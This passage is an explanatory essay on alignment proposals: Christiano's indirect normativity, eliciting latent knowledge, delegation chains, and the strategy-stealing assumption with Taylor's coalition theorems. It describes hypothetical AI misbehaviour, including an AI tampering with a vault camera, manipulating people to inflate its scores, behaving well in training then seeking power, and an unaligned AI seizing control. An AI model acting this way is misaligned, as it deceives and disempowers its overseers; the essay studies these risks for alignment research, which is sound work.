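# Can an AI guided by humanity's distant, considered verdicts keep pace with unaligned rivals?

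## An AI guided by what people will conclude much later

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want. It defines an AI's goal by a process that would work out what is good, instead of writing the goal down directly as a set of rules or a formula for a good outcome. One example, from the EA Forum's reference entry *Indirect normativity*, is to define the goal as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the idea at length.

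One version scores an AI's actions by a distant reflective verdict, meaning the judgment people would reach about an outcome after a long time spent learning and deliberating. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has worked on this version since 2012. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he starts from the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number according to how good it is. Some such function probably describes a person's preferences, but nobody can write it down. Christiano therefore defines it by pointing at a later judgment:

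*U(w)* = the score a person would give to world *w* after reflecting under ideal conditions.

A powerful AI would then take the action *a* for which the expected value of *U(w)* is highest, that is, the average score of the worlds that might follow from *a*, weighted by how likely each one is. Christiano also considers a variant that scores the action itself:

*U′(a)* = the score a person would give to action *a* after the same reflection.

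The variant may be easier to apply. Worlds are enormous, and a person might have to think for a very long time and change a great deal before she could judge one, whereas actions are more familiar. The reflection behind *U′* also needs to be only as wise as the AI it guides, because a verdict that accounted for a good effect the AI cannot foresee could not change what the AI does.

### What people can judge today

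A simpler plan would have people judge outcomes now. The AI would predict the results of each possible action, show people the predictions, and take the action they rated highest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how this can fail, using the example of an AI that protects a diamond in an imaginary vault. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for sequences that earn high ratings. Some of those sequences keep thieves out, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage looks just as good.

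The model could not have predicted the footage correctly without somehow representing the tampering, so it contains the information, but getting it out is difficult. Narrow elicitation means getting an AI to honestly answer questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Examples are whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and whether the people on camera are the ones who were there yesterday or actors playing them.

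Christiano and his co-authors deliberately require little of the AI. It need not teach anybody new concepts, and it may attribute to chance whatever lies beyond human understanding. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. The AI may call this chance, since Alice had no better explanation in mind. But suppose she asks him for the capital of France, and machines have replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled it. If the AI reports that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it at school, it has given a plainly false answer to a question Alice understands, and elicitation has failed.

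Even this is an unsolved problem in their account. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A developer can train a system on questions whose answers people can check, but a system could pass that training either by reporting what is true or by reporting what a person looking at the footage would believe. The two approaches give different answers only in the hard cases, where the person is wrong. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that there is a solution that works in the worst case. Everything that follows assumes that somebody has found one.

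An AI's goal seems to require judging how good an action's consequences are, and narrow elicitation does not answer that question. Judging a future thousands of years away takes facts that honest answers to present-day questions would not convey, and sometimes concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an alien form of life, whose moral importance may depend on ideas people have not yet worked out.

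They get around this by treating the future somewhat like the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their later selves. The questions that remain for today are easy as long as things go well. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI never needs to be right about the borderline cases.

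### The delegation chain

The proposal turns this thought into a goal that an AI could act on by using what can be called a delegation chain. A person picks a delegate they trust, either their own near-future self or someone else. That delegate picks the next one, and so on, until the last delegate judges the outcome.

1. The person looks one day ahead. For each future that the AI is considering, she uses narrow elicitation to find out what happens to her in the next 24 hours: whether she eats, whether anyone hurts her, whether the self she sees on camera is really her.
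2. She picks a delegate, H1, from among all the people in all of those futures. The choice goes to whoever's decisions she would most trust. Usually that is herself tomorrow, though she may prefer someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.
3. H1 picks H2 from the same range of futures, with the same power to question the AI's model. H1 does not exist yet, so the AI has to predict what H1 would say. H2 then picks H3, and so on for a great many rounds.
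4. The chain ends with a delegate called H-limit. The AI takes the action that, on its prediction, H-limit would like most.

In the paper's small example, the candidates for H1 are the person tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and the same person if it leaves the door open. She eats if the door is locked and misses a meal if it is open. She picks the locked door, without trying to work out where either choice would lead in a hundred years. Each link requires a local judgment of this kind, and the delegates become more capable along the chain, until they understand the considerations that bear on the distant future and can judge it as a whole. The AI can act today on a prediction of how the chain would go, so nobody has to live through it first.

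The simple version of this scheme leaves out several complications. Real actions have uncertain results, so the person would be choosing between probability distributions over delegates, and the scheme needs a rule for combining the preferences of the many people who might be the delegate at each link. Each delegate would judge the world around her, instead of leaving all the judging to the last one. A delegate may also find that the AI can no longer get her any food tonight, and wish it had acted differently last week. The AI needs to use that complaint before it makes the mistake, which complicates the scheme considerably. Christiano and colleagues call the proposal imprecise and do not claim that it is necessarily desirable. They offer it to show why narrow elicitation might be enough.

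Small errors could add up over so many links. The authors accept this risk and compare the chain to a bucket brigade, in which each person passes the load to the next. Ordinary life already works this way, since what people do today shapes who they will be tomorrow, and this is the only way people hope to eventually reach good conclusions. The comparison is fair but limited. It makes the chain no worse than life without AI, which is some comfort but no evidence that either ends well. Ordinary life also doesn't include a powerful search for futures that score highly.

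That search is the more serious problem. A person checking on herself a day ahead can see that she has eaten and that nobody has shot her, but she may not see that someone has manipulated her. In the paper's example, a brilliant marketer whose only aim is paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, she decides, by reasoning that looks sound at every step, to devote her life to making paperclips. A chain that ran through her would endorse the result. The proposed remedy relies on such effects being rare unless somebody selects for them. She could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand she would not have cared which. If nearly all the versions of her who watched something else think little of paperclips, the odd verdict reveals the manipulation, even though nobody understands how it worked.

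This remedy can fail. Suppose people stay sane only in air much like today's, and most other mixtures would slowly derange them. An AI that trusted the typical verdict across all mixtures would accept the judgment of deranged people. The authors would correct for this with a presumption in favour of conditions close to those humans have adapted to. They describe their approach to manipulation as their best current guess. It also requires the AI to answer questions about how things might have gone otherwise, which may be a separate unsolved problem.

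A forerunner of the chain, Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), defined an AI's goal in terms of what a particular person would conclude in a favourable hypothetical setting, with a computer to help her. He did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. In a later reply to the forum question *What is paul-boxing?*, he said the scheme had never really needed to model a person sealed in a box, and he summed up the indirect idea as telling the AI to ask people when the time comes.

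### Acting now, and against rivals

Waiting to ask people makes little sense for an AI that has to act today. The authors do not expect any AI to predict in detail what people will think in the distant future, which raises a practical worry with three parts.

One part of the problem is whether an AI that cannot tell what the verdict will be has any reason to prefer one action to another now. Christiano argues in Arbital that such an AI can still act sensibly given its uncertainty, much as the person herself would. The local judgments in the chain help because they already rank some actions. For example, they rank a future in which she eats above one in which she does not.

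Another question is whether the AI can gather resources. Keeping people fed and safe takes far fewer resources than gaining influence over the long-run future, and the AI would have to gain that influence for people who have not yet said what they want it for.

The hardest question is whether an AI guided by people's later conclusions can keep up with an unaligned competitor, an AI pursuing long-run goals that conflict with what people want. An AI built to make paperclips doesn't have to feed anyone or wait for people's verdict. Without such a rival, the problem mostly disappears. Christiano and colleagues point out that if no AI can gain influence over the far future, an aligned one loses nothing by attending to near-term concerns. Their AI has to look far ahead only because others may be doing so at people's expense.

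Here, an AI is competitive if it can gain and hold influence about as well as an unaligned AI of similar ability and resources. If a small aligned system loses to a much larger unaligned one, that does not show that its goal was a handicap.

Christiano observes that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since a developer can always build a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much a developer gives up by choosing a safe design. If a safe design performs much worse, the developers who adopt it fall behind those who do not, and the most powerful systems then come from whoever will accept the greatest risk of catastrophe, or from somebody who would welcome an unaligned AI. One careful developer cannot prevent that. A government could, with difficulty, impose caution at home, but a country that held back its own industry would risk losing its lead to a less prudent one, so the solution has to be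 international. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the vault. People could refuse to build AI that carries out plans no human can follow, but if such AI turns out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy it anyway.

Christiano expects societies to accept some loss of performance for the sake of safety, but argues that each further loss makes agreement harder to reach. He still wants the share of resources devoted to alignment to shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful. Part of his reason is that people can often see that a design will reduce performance but can rarely say by how much, and their guesses tend to be too hopeful. The argument weakens if governments turn out to be good at restraining dangerous AI, or if the performance gap proves small, but a developer would have to choose a design before anyone had measured the gap.

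ARC holds that an AI guided by what people will conclude much later can keep pace, because it can gather flexible influence, such as money, security or knowledge, and let people decide later how to use it. This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that humans can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain such influence. Others expect the AI to fall behind because, unlike its rivals, it has to protect people and act within moral limits. A third group would have AI follow what people would judge sooner about each action, or would have developers and governments limit the competition.

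They disagree about whether the best plan now depends on what people will finally want, and whether anyone can tell which plans leave people in control. They also disagree about how much of a disadvantage human needs, scruples and spending are in a race, and whether waiting protects enough to justify what is lost by it.

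## The case that such an AI can keep pace

An AI whose score depends on what people will conclude much later seems to need a forecast of their conclusions, and nobody expects an AI to produce one in any detail. Christiano and colleagues reply that it needs almost none of that forecast. The AI has to keep people safe, acquire flexible influence on their behalf, and use that influence once they have worked out what they want. Similarly, a trustee looking after a young child's inheritance doesn't know whether the child will become a farmer or a pianist, but she can keep the child healthy, invest the money and stop other people from taking it.

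Deferring to later people makes sense if they are better placed to decide, and they would have large advantages. They could think for generations and build any tool available to people now, including any other kind of AI that someone might have proposed in 2021. If even they cannot work out what to do, the authors think there is no real hope of a solution. The authors worry more that people who choose to grow and learn cautiously will become irrelevant in the meantime.

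Christiano thinks this pressure will grow quickly once it starts. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years. A lot would happen in that time, and he said things would go well only if some AI systems looked out for people's interests throughout.

### The argument as nine premises

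The argument takes up several pages of the paper's appendix on indirect normativity. It reduces to nine premises, each followed by a label showing whether the authors argue for it or only hope it holds.

1. Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to acquire flexible influence and preserve option value, the worth of keeping choices open. (Hoped for)
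2. People are content for AI systems mostly to wait until future people work out what is good, and meanwhile to do only the basics that present-day moral views call for. Doing those basics is compatible with gathering resources and keeping people safe. (Hoped for)
3. The AI can reason about what people want and what future people will say, at least at the level of complexity found in the paper itself. (Hoped for)
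4. The people in the delegation chain are basically reasonable and can reason correctly at the same level. (Hoped for)
5. The AI can tell that future people will be unhappy if they end up disempowered, and this is enough for it to rank plans approximately. (Argued)
6. The AI can work out which plans lead to power by using the same rules of thumb as an unaligned AI. (Argued)
7. The AI is as smart as its unaligned competitors. (Hoped for)
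8. It meets a minimum standard of competence in reasoning about people. (Hoped for)
9. It answers questions about predicted futures honestly. (Hoped for, and the subject of ARC's research)

Christiano and colleagues call the first four critical, and they give the last three as the conditions under which they currently expect good outcomes.

The appendix contains no argument for premises 1 and 2, which together are roughly what Christiano calls strategy stealing. Feeding and sheltering everyone would probably take a powerful AI few resources. Protecting people could take far more if a rival is attacking them.

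Premise 2 is partly about what people would tolerate. An AI that mostly waits would still respond to hunger or cruelty, because people's current moral views require it. It would put off the harder questions about what the long-run future should contain.

What people want now can be a poor guide, however. Under the forum question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a commenter worried about training AI on how much people like its actions, because some people sincerely want to hurt others to get ahead, would resist any attempt to change them, and could each have an AI of their own. Someone working on the approach replied that AI should give people time, space and safety to work out what they want. Every proposal they had seen for AI to replace ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad to them, and they wanted people to decide when and how AI enters that deliberation, without pressure to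 deploy a system just to remain competitive. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because if people who want to hurt others also have AIs gathering influence for them, they too will become more powerful during the wait.

Premises 3 and 4 take the paper's own reasoning as the standard. An AI that can follow the argument will see that the people it serves would want it to gather resources, even if none of them has asked it to. The delegates must also think clearly. If a delegate always picked the successor who flattered her most, the chain would lead to a bad outcome, however well the AI predicted her choices. The paper's preferred approach is to give her machine help, for example from two AI systems that debate which delegate she should trust and support their claims by questioning the model about what will happen.

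### Ranking plans without knowing the verdict

Premise 5 addresses the worry that the AI would have no reason to prefer one long-term plan to another. Suppose it cannot tell whether people in a thousand years will want to settle other planets or leave them untouched. Control of the launch sites would help them in either case, since people who want the planets left alone still have to stop others from mining them. A plan that lets a paperclip-making AI take the launch sites fails under both verdicts. The AI can therefore prefer a plan that keeps people in control without knowing what they will want to do with the planets.

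This ranking requires very little knowledge of psychology. The AI has to know that people object to losing the ability to affect what happens, and it has to count losing control to the AI itself as a case of that. Christiano told Filan that such a loss might look like a person who is very rich on paper giving instructions to her subordinates and seeing nothing happen. She cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. A plan that earned her a fortune but left her in that position would have gained influence for somebody else.

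The AI's ranking of plans would be rough, since the claim is only that it could make approximate judgments about what distant people would want, based on an understanding of at least some kinds of long-term influence. The ranking would separate plans that leave people with more power from plans that leave them with less, but it would not distinguish between two plans that leave people equally powerful and treat animals very differently along the way. To choose between those, the AI would have to fall back on the basics in premise 2, which draw on what people believe now.

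Premise 6 explains how the AI could recognise the plans that lead to power. An unaligned AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in a thousand years cannot plan every step towards them either. It has to use rules of thumb to judge which actions today will leave it with money, allies, secure computers or useful knowledge. Almost none of those rules concern paperclips, so an aligned AI of equal ability could apply the same ones and hold what it gains for people. Even if the two reason equally well about power, the rival might gain more of it by using methods that people would forbid, so the reply also relies on the strategy-stealing assumption.

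If no AI can steer the distant future, the aligned one gives nothing up by attending to near-term concerns. If rivals can steer it, an equally capable aligned AI can understand how. The dangerous case is one in which rivals can influence the far future and the aligned AI cannot, and the argument depends on premise 7 to exclude it.

### Reasoning about the chain of delegates

The AI also has to reason about a long series of people who each hand over to the next. Christiano and colleagues think this is closely analogous to what a paperclip maker has to do, though it looks much stranger. An unaligned AI acquires resources that later copies of itself will use to acquire more for still later copies, so it has to judge today how well the whole series will go. On this view, the aligned AI's only extra work is to understand people's local preferences, namely what they mean by safety and how they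 want to change from one day to the next.

The authors write as if the AI compared every possible world explicitly, but they expect that in practice it would use heuristics. These would predict some features of a future without examining the rest, so neither AI would work through its series link by link. The authors consider a careful analysis of this important but do not attempt one.

They apply the same reasoning to conditional questions. The chain requires the AI to say, for instance, how a person would answer next week if the AI took one action now and another later. The authors are unsure whether this is reasonable to ask. They find it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead has to consider such questions anyway, at least implicitly.

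The comparison with an unaligned AI's successors supports the claim about power better than it supports the chain of delegates. An unaligned AI would try to build successors that share its goals. Human delegates should change their minds as they learn, which is why the AI consults them, so it has more to predict. A rival also only needs to predict futures it considers likely. If each delegate picks her favourite successor from a wide range of futures, the chain could lead to somebody in a very unlikely world, and gaining power would give the AI little practice at predicting her. Limiting the chain to delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist would ease the problem but leave people with a narrower choice of whom to trust.

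### Matching a rival's ability and answering honestly

ARC has a rough plan for securing premise 7. Christiano and colleagues explain it with a deliberately silly example in which baking is the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI. Developers train a system called Cakey by scoring its cakes from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes as 10s forever. The developers want Cakey's skill without its goal.

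The developers would start by searching for instructions that let a person with AI assistance bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's. The best instructions might be opaque, such as advice to run a certain physics simulation with no explanation of what it represents. The developers would then need narrow elicitation to connect the simulation to familiar ideas, such as people being alive. Next, the assisted person would score predicted futures, favouring those in which people are safe, options stay open and later people decide what to aim for. Finally, the developers would train a new AI on those scores, hoping it would use Cakey's abilities to help people.

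"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" builds competitiveness into its definition of success. An AI that answers honestly must run in about the same time as the unaligned system it replaces and do the original task about as well. An AI that needed ten times the computing power would fail this test even if all its answers were true. The paper's authors expect many potential problems at every step, and they believe that much of the difficulty lies in eliciting what an AI knows. Even an AI that met these requirements might behave well during training and seek power once deployed. They think that techniques for eliciting knowledge would probably help with that as well.

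Premise 8 requires much less. An AI that can compete in a human economy must already predict customers, officials and business partners fairly well, so it would be odd if it didn't understand that people mind being powerless.

Premise 9 is still a research problem. More than four years after ARC's paper, Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) formally defined the task of eliciting an AI's knowledge, using causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's decisions, its goals and facts about its environment affect one another. They start from the view that it may be hard to design an AI to be honest, especially when people ask it about things that are hidden from them. A precise definition makes it easier to say what would count as a solution, but it doesn't solve the problem. Without premise 9, premise 7 becomes dangerous, because people would have an AI that is very good at gathering power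 and no way to check whom the power is for.

### When pleasing people is easier than gaining influence

Suppose the AI scores a complicated plan that would take many years by predicting how happy people will be with the result. Future people are better judges than present ones because they will understand events that nobody could follow today and will know whether the AI can do what they ask. But the AI could also raise its score by manipulating people into being delighted with whatever happened, and Christiano and colleagues worry that this might be much easier than making money in a competitive economy.

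Nobody would complain afterwards. Christiano told Filan that something similar happens to whole societies, where people who go down a bad path end up happy with where they are and there is no one outside the system to tell them to try again.

ARC's fix is to have people in one possible future judge a different one. They learn about that other future by questioning the current AI about its predictions, much as a person today would question it about the diamond in the vault. The AI can no longer improve a future's score by making the people in that future easy to please. ARC describes this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt proposed in 2018. In decoupled learning, a system learns how good one situation is from feedback that people give in another.

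A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The AI has three plans:

- Gather and protect: it keeps people safe and acquires influence that they can use later.
- Protect only: it keeps people safe but acquires nothing, and a rival ends up owning most of the world.
- Manipulate: it acquires nothing and persuades people to be delighted with everything.

Each row of the table gives the marks out of ten that people from one of these futures would award to all three.

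| Judges come from | Gather and protect | Protect only | Manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and protect | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Protect only | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Manipulate | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without the fix, each plan's score is the mark it gets from people in the future it produces. "Gather and protect" scores 8, "protect only" scores 3 and "manipulate" scores 10, so the AI manipulates people. With the fix, each plan's score is the average mark it gets from people in the other two futures. "Gather and protect" scores (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, "protect only" scores (3 + 10) / 2 = 6.5, and "manipulate" scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, so the AI gathers influence and protects people. The manipulated people still give high marks, but those marks now count only toward the other plans.

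A more targeted manipulation might make people want one outcome, such as a world full of paperclips. Suppose these people give their own future a 10 and each of the other two a 2. Gather and protect then scores 5, protect only scores 2.5 and manipulate still scores 1, so the fix works again.

It can fail if the AI is considering several plans that would give people the same taste. Suppose there are three manipulative plans alongside the original two. Each manipulated future gets a 10 from the inhabitants of each of the other two manipulated futures and a 1 from those of each of the two remaining futures, an average of 5.5. Gather and protect gets one 8 and three 2s, an average of 3.5. The AI goes back to manipulating people, because most of the judges now share the distorted taste.

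Averaging is a simplification. Christiano and colleagues give no scoring rule, and their delegation chain would choose judges by trust instead of giving everybody an equal vote. Any rule must still keep manipulated judges from dominating the rest, so the fix depends on their earlier assumption that successful manipulation is rare among the futures that look equally good to a person beforehand.

The authors admit to several serious complications and single out the possibility that the judge's preferences differ from those of everybody in the world she is judging. People in one future might have come to value solitude through careful, honest reflection, and a judge from a more sociable future might mark them down for it. Her low mark would look the same as the low mark a manipulated world deserves. The authors still think the basic idea can probably work.

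People's attachment to their own future creates another difficulty. They may discover that the AI failed to gather resources only at the end, when they ask for something and it cannot deliver. Their disappointment should lead the AI to choose a better plan today. But someone may keep quiet if she realises that her complaint would lead the AI to bring about a world without her in it. If people also rate highly whichever future looks most like their own, the AI loses much of its reason to gather influence.

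Rivals can manipulate people too. To notice this, the AI has to consider what a rival might have done differently, as well as its own options. It might know that somebody is trying to influence people without being able to identify the particular tricks. The authors hope that if it can reason in general terms about the effects of a rival's scheming, it can also estimate what people would have concluded without that scheming. They think this is plausible but far from certain.

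## The strategy-stealing assumption and the theorem behind it

ARC's reply relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano named after a proof about board games. The main argument for the assumption comes from a theorem about coalitions.

### Stealing a strategy in an ordinary game

In Hex, Red and Blue take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board. Red wins by connecting the top to the bottom, and Blue by connecting the left side to the right. A full board always contains exactly one such connection, so draws are impossible. John Nash showed that whoever moves first can win with perfect play. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) retells his argument.

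Suppose Red moves first and Blue has a strategy that beats anything Red can do. Red colours any hexagon, ignores it, and then plays as though she had moved second, using a mirrored copy of Blue's strategy. If the strategy tells her to take the hexagon she already has, she takes another at random and ignores that one instead. An extra hexagon can never hurt her, so she wins, which contradicts the assumption that Blue's strategy beats anything she can do. Blue therefore has no such strategy, and since the game can't end in a draw, Red must have one.

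The argument doesn't help Red choose a move, because the strategy she copies doesn't exist. The same problem arises in Chomp, where two players take turns eating a rectangular chocolate bar whose top right square is poisoned. A player picks a square and eats it, along with every remaining square that is no higher and no further right. Whoever eats the poison loses. The first player could start by eating only the bottom left square. If that isn't a winning move, her opponent has a winning reply. But any reply would have eaten the bottom left square anyway, so she could have made that move herself at the start. Either way she has a winning first move, but the proof doesn't identify it.

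Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard for two broad families of games, one containing Hex and the other containing Chomp. This makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for tasks this hard. For the Hex family, they build a new symmetric game around two copies of a partly filled Hex board. The opening move in the new game amounts to choosing which colour to play. The first player certainly has a winning move, but to find it she has to work out who is winning on the original board, which earlier work had proved to be hard. Some games in these families are still easy, for example when every opening move is equivalent.

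Like Red, people facing an unaligned AI could have a strategy available that is as good as the AI's but be unable to find it in time. ARC's reply works only if they can find it.

### What a coalition can guarantee

Christiano's argument starts from the work of Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who studied how large a share of a prize a coalition can guarantee itself when everyone is competing for it.

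- Each of *n* players chooses an action from the same set.
- The shares depend on those actions and on some fact *x* about the world, which the players may not know.
- No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, which makes it a unit-sum game.
- The game is symmetric if the players are interchangeable, so that players who swapped actions would also swap shares.
- A coalition is a set of players who act together. Its policy is a probability distribution over the actions its members might take.

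Theorem 1 states that for any number of players and any ε above zero, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε.

Taylor proves it by constructing such a game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to *k*, where *k* is at least 1/ε, and the players who picked the most popular number split the prize. A majority coalition picks a number at random and has all its members choose it, so its number always wins. An outsider has a 1 in *k* chance of guessing that number. There are at most *n*/2 outsiders, and one who guesses correctly gets at most 2/*n* of the prize, so together they expect at most 1/*k* of it. With 100 numbers, 51 players out of 100 can limit the other 49 to an expected total of at most 1% of the prize.

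It follows that a minority has no strategy that protects it in every symmetric game, so Taylor looks for strategies that majorities can rely on. Theorem 2 gives one for any symmetric unit-sum game and any whole number *k* greater than 1. If a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, then whatever policies the other players adopt, it has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. The guarantee holds for every value of *x*.

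The proof has three steps.

1. Treat all the other players as a single opposing coalition.
2. Split the majority into *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing coalition. Any players left over can do as they like.
3. Have each team draw its actions independently from the opposing coalition's own distribution.

There are now *k* teams, counting the opponents, and all of them behave alike. Since the game is symmetric, each team has the same expected share. The shares add up to at most 1, so the opponents get at most 1/*k*, and the majority gets the rest.

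Suppose one unaligned AI faces 99 human groups of the same size, so *k* is 100. Each of the 100 players can put its effort into data centres or farmland, and the AI chooses data centres with 70% probability. If each human group makes its own 70/30 draw, every player expects 1% of the prize and the humans together expect 99%. They don't need to know whether data centres or farmland will be more valuable, because the AI's bet is no better than theirs in either case.

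The groups have to make their draws separately. Suppose the whole prize goes to whoever chose the less popular option, or to everybody equally if they all chose the same one. If all 99 human groups followed a single draw, the AI would choose the other option 42% of the time and take everything, raising its expected share from 1% to about 43%.

Separate draws also make spying less of a problem. Taylor points out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. In Theorem 1, all members of the majority share a secret, which would be hard to keep. In Theorem 2, nobody has to coordinate with more people than the opponents do.

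### A majority that loses

One reader thought Theorem 2 might mean that a majority never loses a symmetric zero-sum game, in which gains and losses cancel out. He retracted this after someone gave a counterexample.

Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money equally. If they all choose the same colour, no money changes hands. Two players form a coalition, and one chooses red and the other blue. The remaining three form their own coalition and may look at the pair's choices before making theirs.

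If all three members of the trio choose blue, four players pay a dollar and the pair's red player collects four, so the pair gains $3. If two choose blue and one chooses red, three players pay a dollar and two collect $1.50 each, so the pair gains 50 cents and the trio loses 50 cents. The same holds with the colours swapped, so the trio loses whatever it does. Two of its members could copy the pair and also gain 50 cents between them, but the third would lose a dollar.

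The example is consistent with Theorem 2. Adding a dollar to each player's result and dividing by five turns it into a unit-sum game, in which the trio has 60% of the players and gets 50% of the prize. The theorem guarantees a group of that size only half the prize. To be sure of two thirds, the trio would need at least two thirds of the players.

In general, if the majority can form *q* complete teams, each the size of the opposing coalition, it can guarantee itself *q*/(*q* + 1) of the prize. Versions of the colour game with more colours show that no better guarantee is possible. The table gives examples with 100 players.

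| Unaligned players | Human players | Complete human teams | Share humans can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99% |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 90% |
| 30 | 70 | 2, with 10 players left over | 67% |
| 40 | 60 | 1, with 20 players left over | 50% |
| 51 | 49 | None | Close to nothing |

Leftover players hurt a large majority very little, and not at all against a single opponent. They matter when the two sides are closer in size.

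The majority must also know the opponents' policy, meaning the probability they give each action, but it doesn't have to see which one they choose. Taylor regards copying as a major problem outside the model, where the right action depends on the actor's circumstances. Drilling for oil, for example, is a good plan for the owner of an oil field but a poor one for a hospital. She suggests thinking of an action as a rule for turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. It isn't obvious how to infer such a rule from a rival's behaviour, and she leaves the question open.

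### From coalitions to the long-run future

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the theorem to a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. Christiano hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to uses that people like. This follows only if, whatever the AI can do to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can do something analogous that gains them similar flexible influence.

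Christiano gives some reasons to think the long-run future resembles a unit-sum game. That future depends roughly on which outcomes are possible and how much influence different preferences have. Present choices hardly affect what is possible, which depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but people's decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. He also expects groups with different preferences to settle eventually on efficient outcomes, where no change would suit everybody better, although he admits that bargaining can fail. Unless people go extinct, present choices would then mainly affect how influence is divided.

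The case for copying a rival's strategy is strongest when the goal is money or other resources. If an unaligned AI makes a fortune in some market, an aligned one can follow the same plan, with the proceeds going to a different owner.

Other kinds of plan are harder to copy. An AI might work mainly with those who share its values. Its opponents can do the same only if their values are at least as common, so a minority can't copy a majority in this respect. Christiano's most awkward example is a parliament with obscure rules that favour one set of values. The other side can't exploit those rules, so people would have to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and he isn't sure that even this would be enough.

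He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided that people then think about how it might fail. His post lists eleven possible failures, and he considers the most important to be that people may not know how to build aligned AI at all. He also thinks a large majority wouldn't have to rely on copying, because it could stop a minority from doing something harmful.

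Many readers doubted that the approximation is so good. A poll on the forum page asked how likely it was that people could basically act as if the assumption were true. The 23 users who answered gave a median probability of 28%, and only four went above 50%. They were volunteers on a specialist forum, so their answers are weak evidence about the assumption, but they show that most people did not share Christiano's view, even among those who took the idea seriously.

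The argument also depends heavily on the starting position. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that if people had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other, they would probably keep at least 99%. He found it less clear how the world would get there. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway, and there he would expect unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. He could imagine the 99% case arising if people had mostly solved alignment but somebody still built an unaligned system, by accident or out of malice.

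### Three claims under one name

Wei Dai, who commented on Christiano's post at length, noticed that people were using the name for different claims.

Christiano uses the strategy-stealing assumption as a premise. Someone defending an alignment method might argue that the method leads to an acceptable outcome if people can match an unaligned AI's strategies. That argument can be valid whether or not the assumption is true.

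Others treat the assumption as a research goal, something researchers should work to make true. Wei Dai pointed out that this makes sense only if success would get people most of what they really want and isn't too hard to achieve. Otherwise, people might do better to seek a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AI altogether, or to get the world's governments to prevent it together. Christiano agreed that the goal would benefit from its own name.

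A stronger claim is that people who keep their share of influence will end up with a good outcome. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this, since it concerns only how the prize is divided. People could keep 99% of the influence and then waste it. Christiano told Wei Dai that he worries about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai suggested that the most valuable decisions might have to be made early, in which case people could match every rival and still lose by waiting.

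ARC's reply depends on both the premise and the stronger claim.

### What the aligned AI copies

Wei Dai objected that a rival's long-term plan might be hidden, or too subtle for people to understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI doesn't need to see the plan, because it would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find it. So the aligned AI would not need to watch its rival and imitate it, though the word "stealing" suggests that.

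Wei Dai wasn't satisfied, because an unaligned AI finds its plans by working backwards from a definite goal, such as a number of paperclips, and the aligned AI has no such goal to start from. He proposed calling the idea "strategy matching" instead. Christiano replied that the assumption is precisely that a good plan for changing the distant future can be turned into a good plan for gaining flexible influence. Whether good plans for different goals are similar is a separate dispute.

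*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the problem with investment firms. Suppose an investor accidentally gives $50 of her $100 to a rival who triples his money every year, while she can only double hers. After five years she has about 12% of their combined wealth, and after ten years less than 2%. Copying his method would keep her at half, but she may not know what it is or may be unable to carry it out. If he makes his money with a machine learning model and she employs nobody who could build one, knowing his general approach won't help. The more detail she has about his method, the less skill she needs to copy it, and with his source code and data she could do so without any expertise.

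The essay uses this to argue for interpretability research, which studies how AI systems reach their decisions. It also helps show what Christiano's answer requires. If people can't follow the rival's plan or devise one as good, they need an AI that can and that works for them. His assumption would then be of little use to anyone who hadn't already solved alignment, which is why he puts the failure to solve it first.

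### Measuring whether an AI favours some goals

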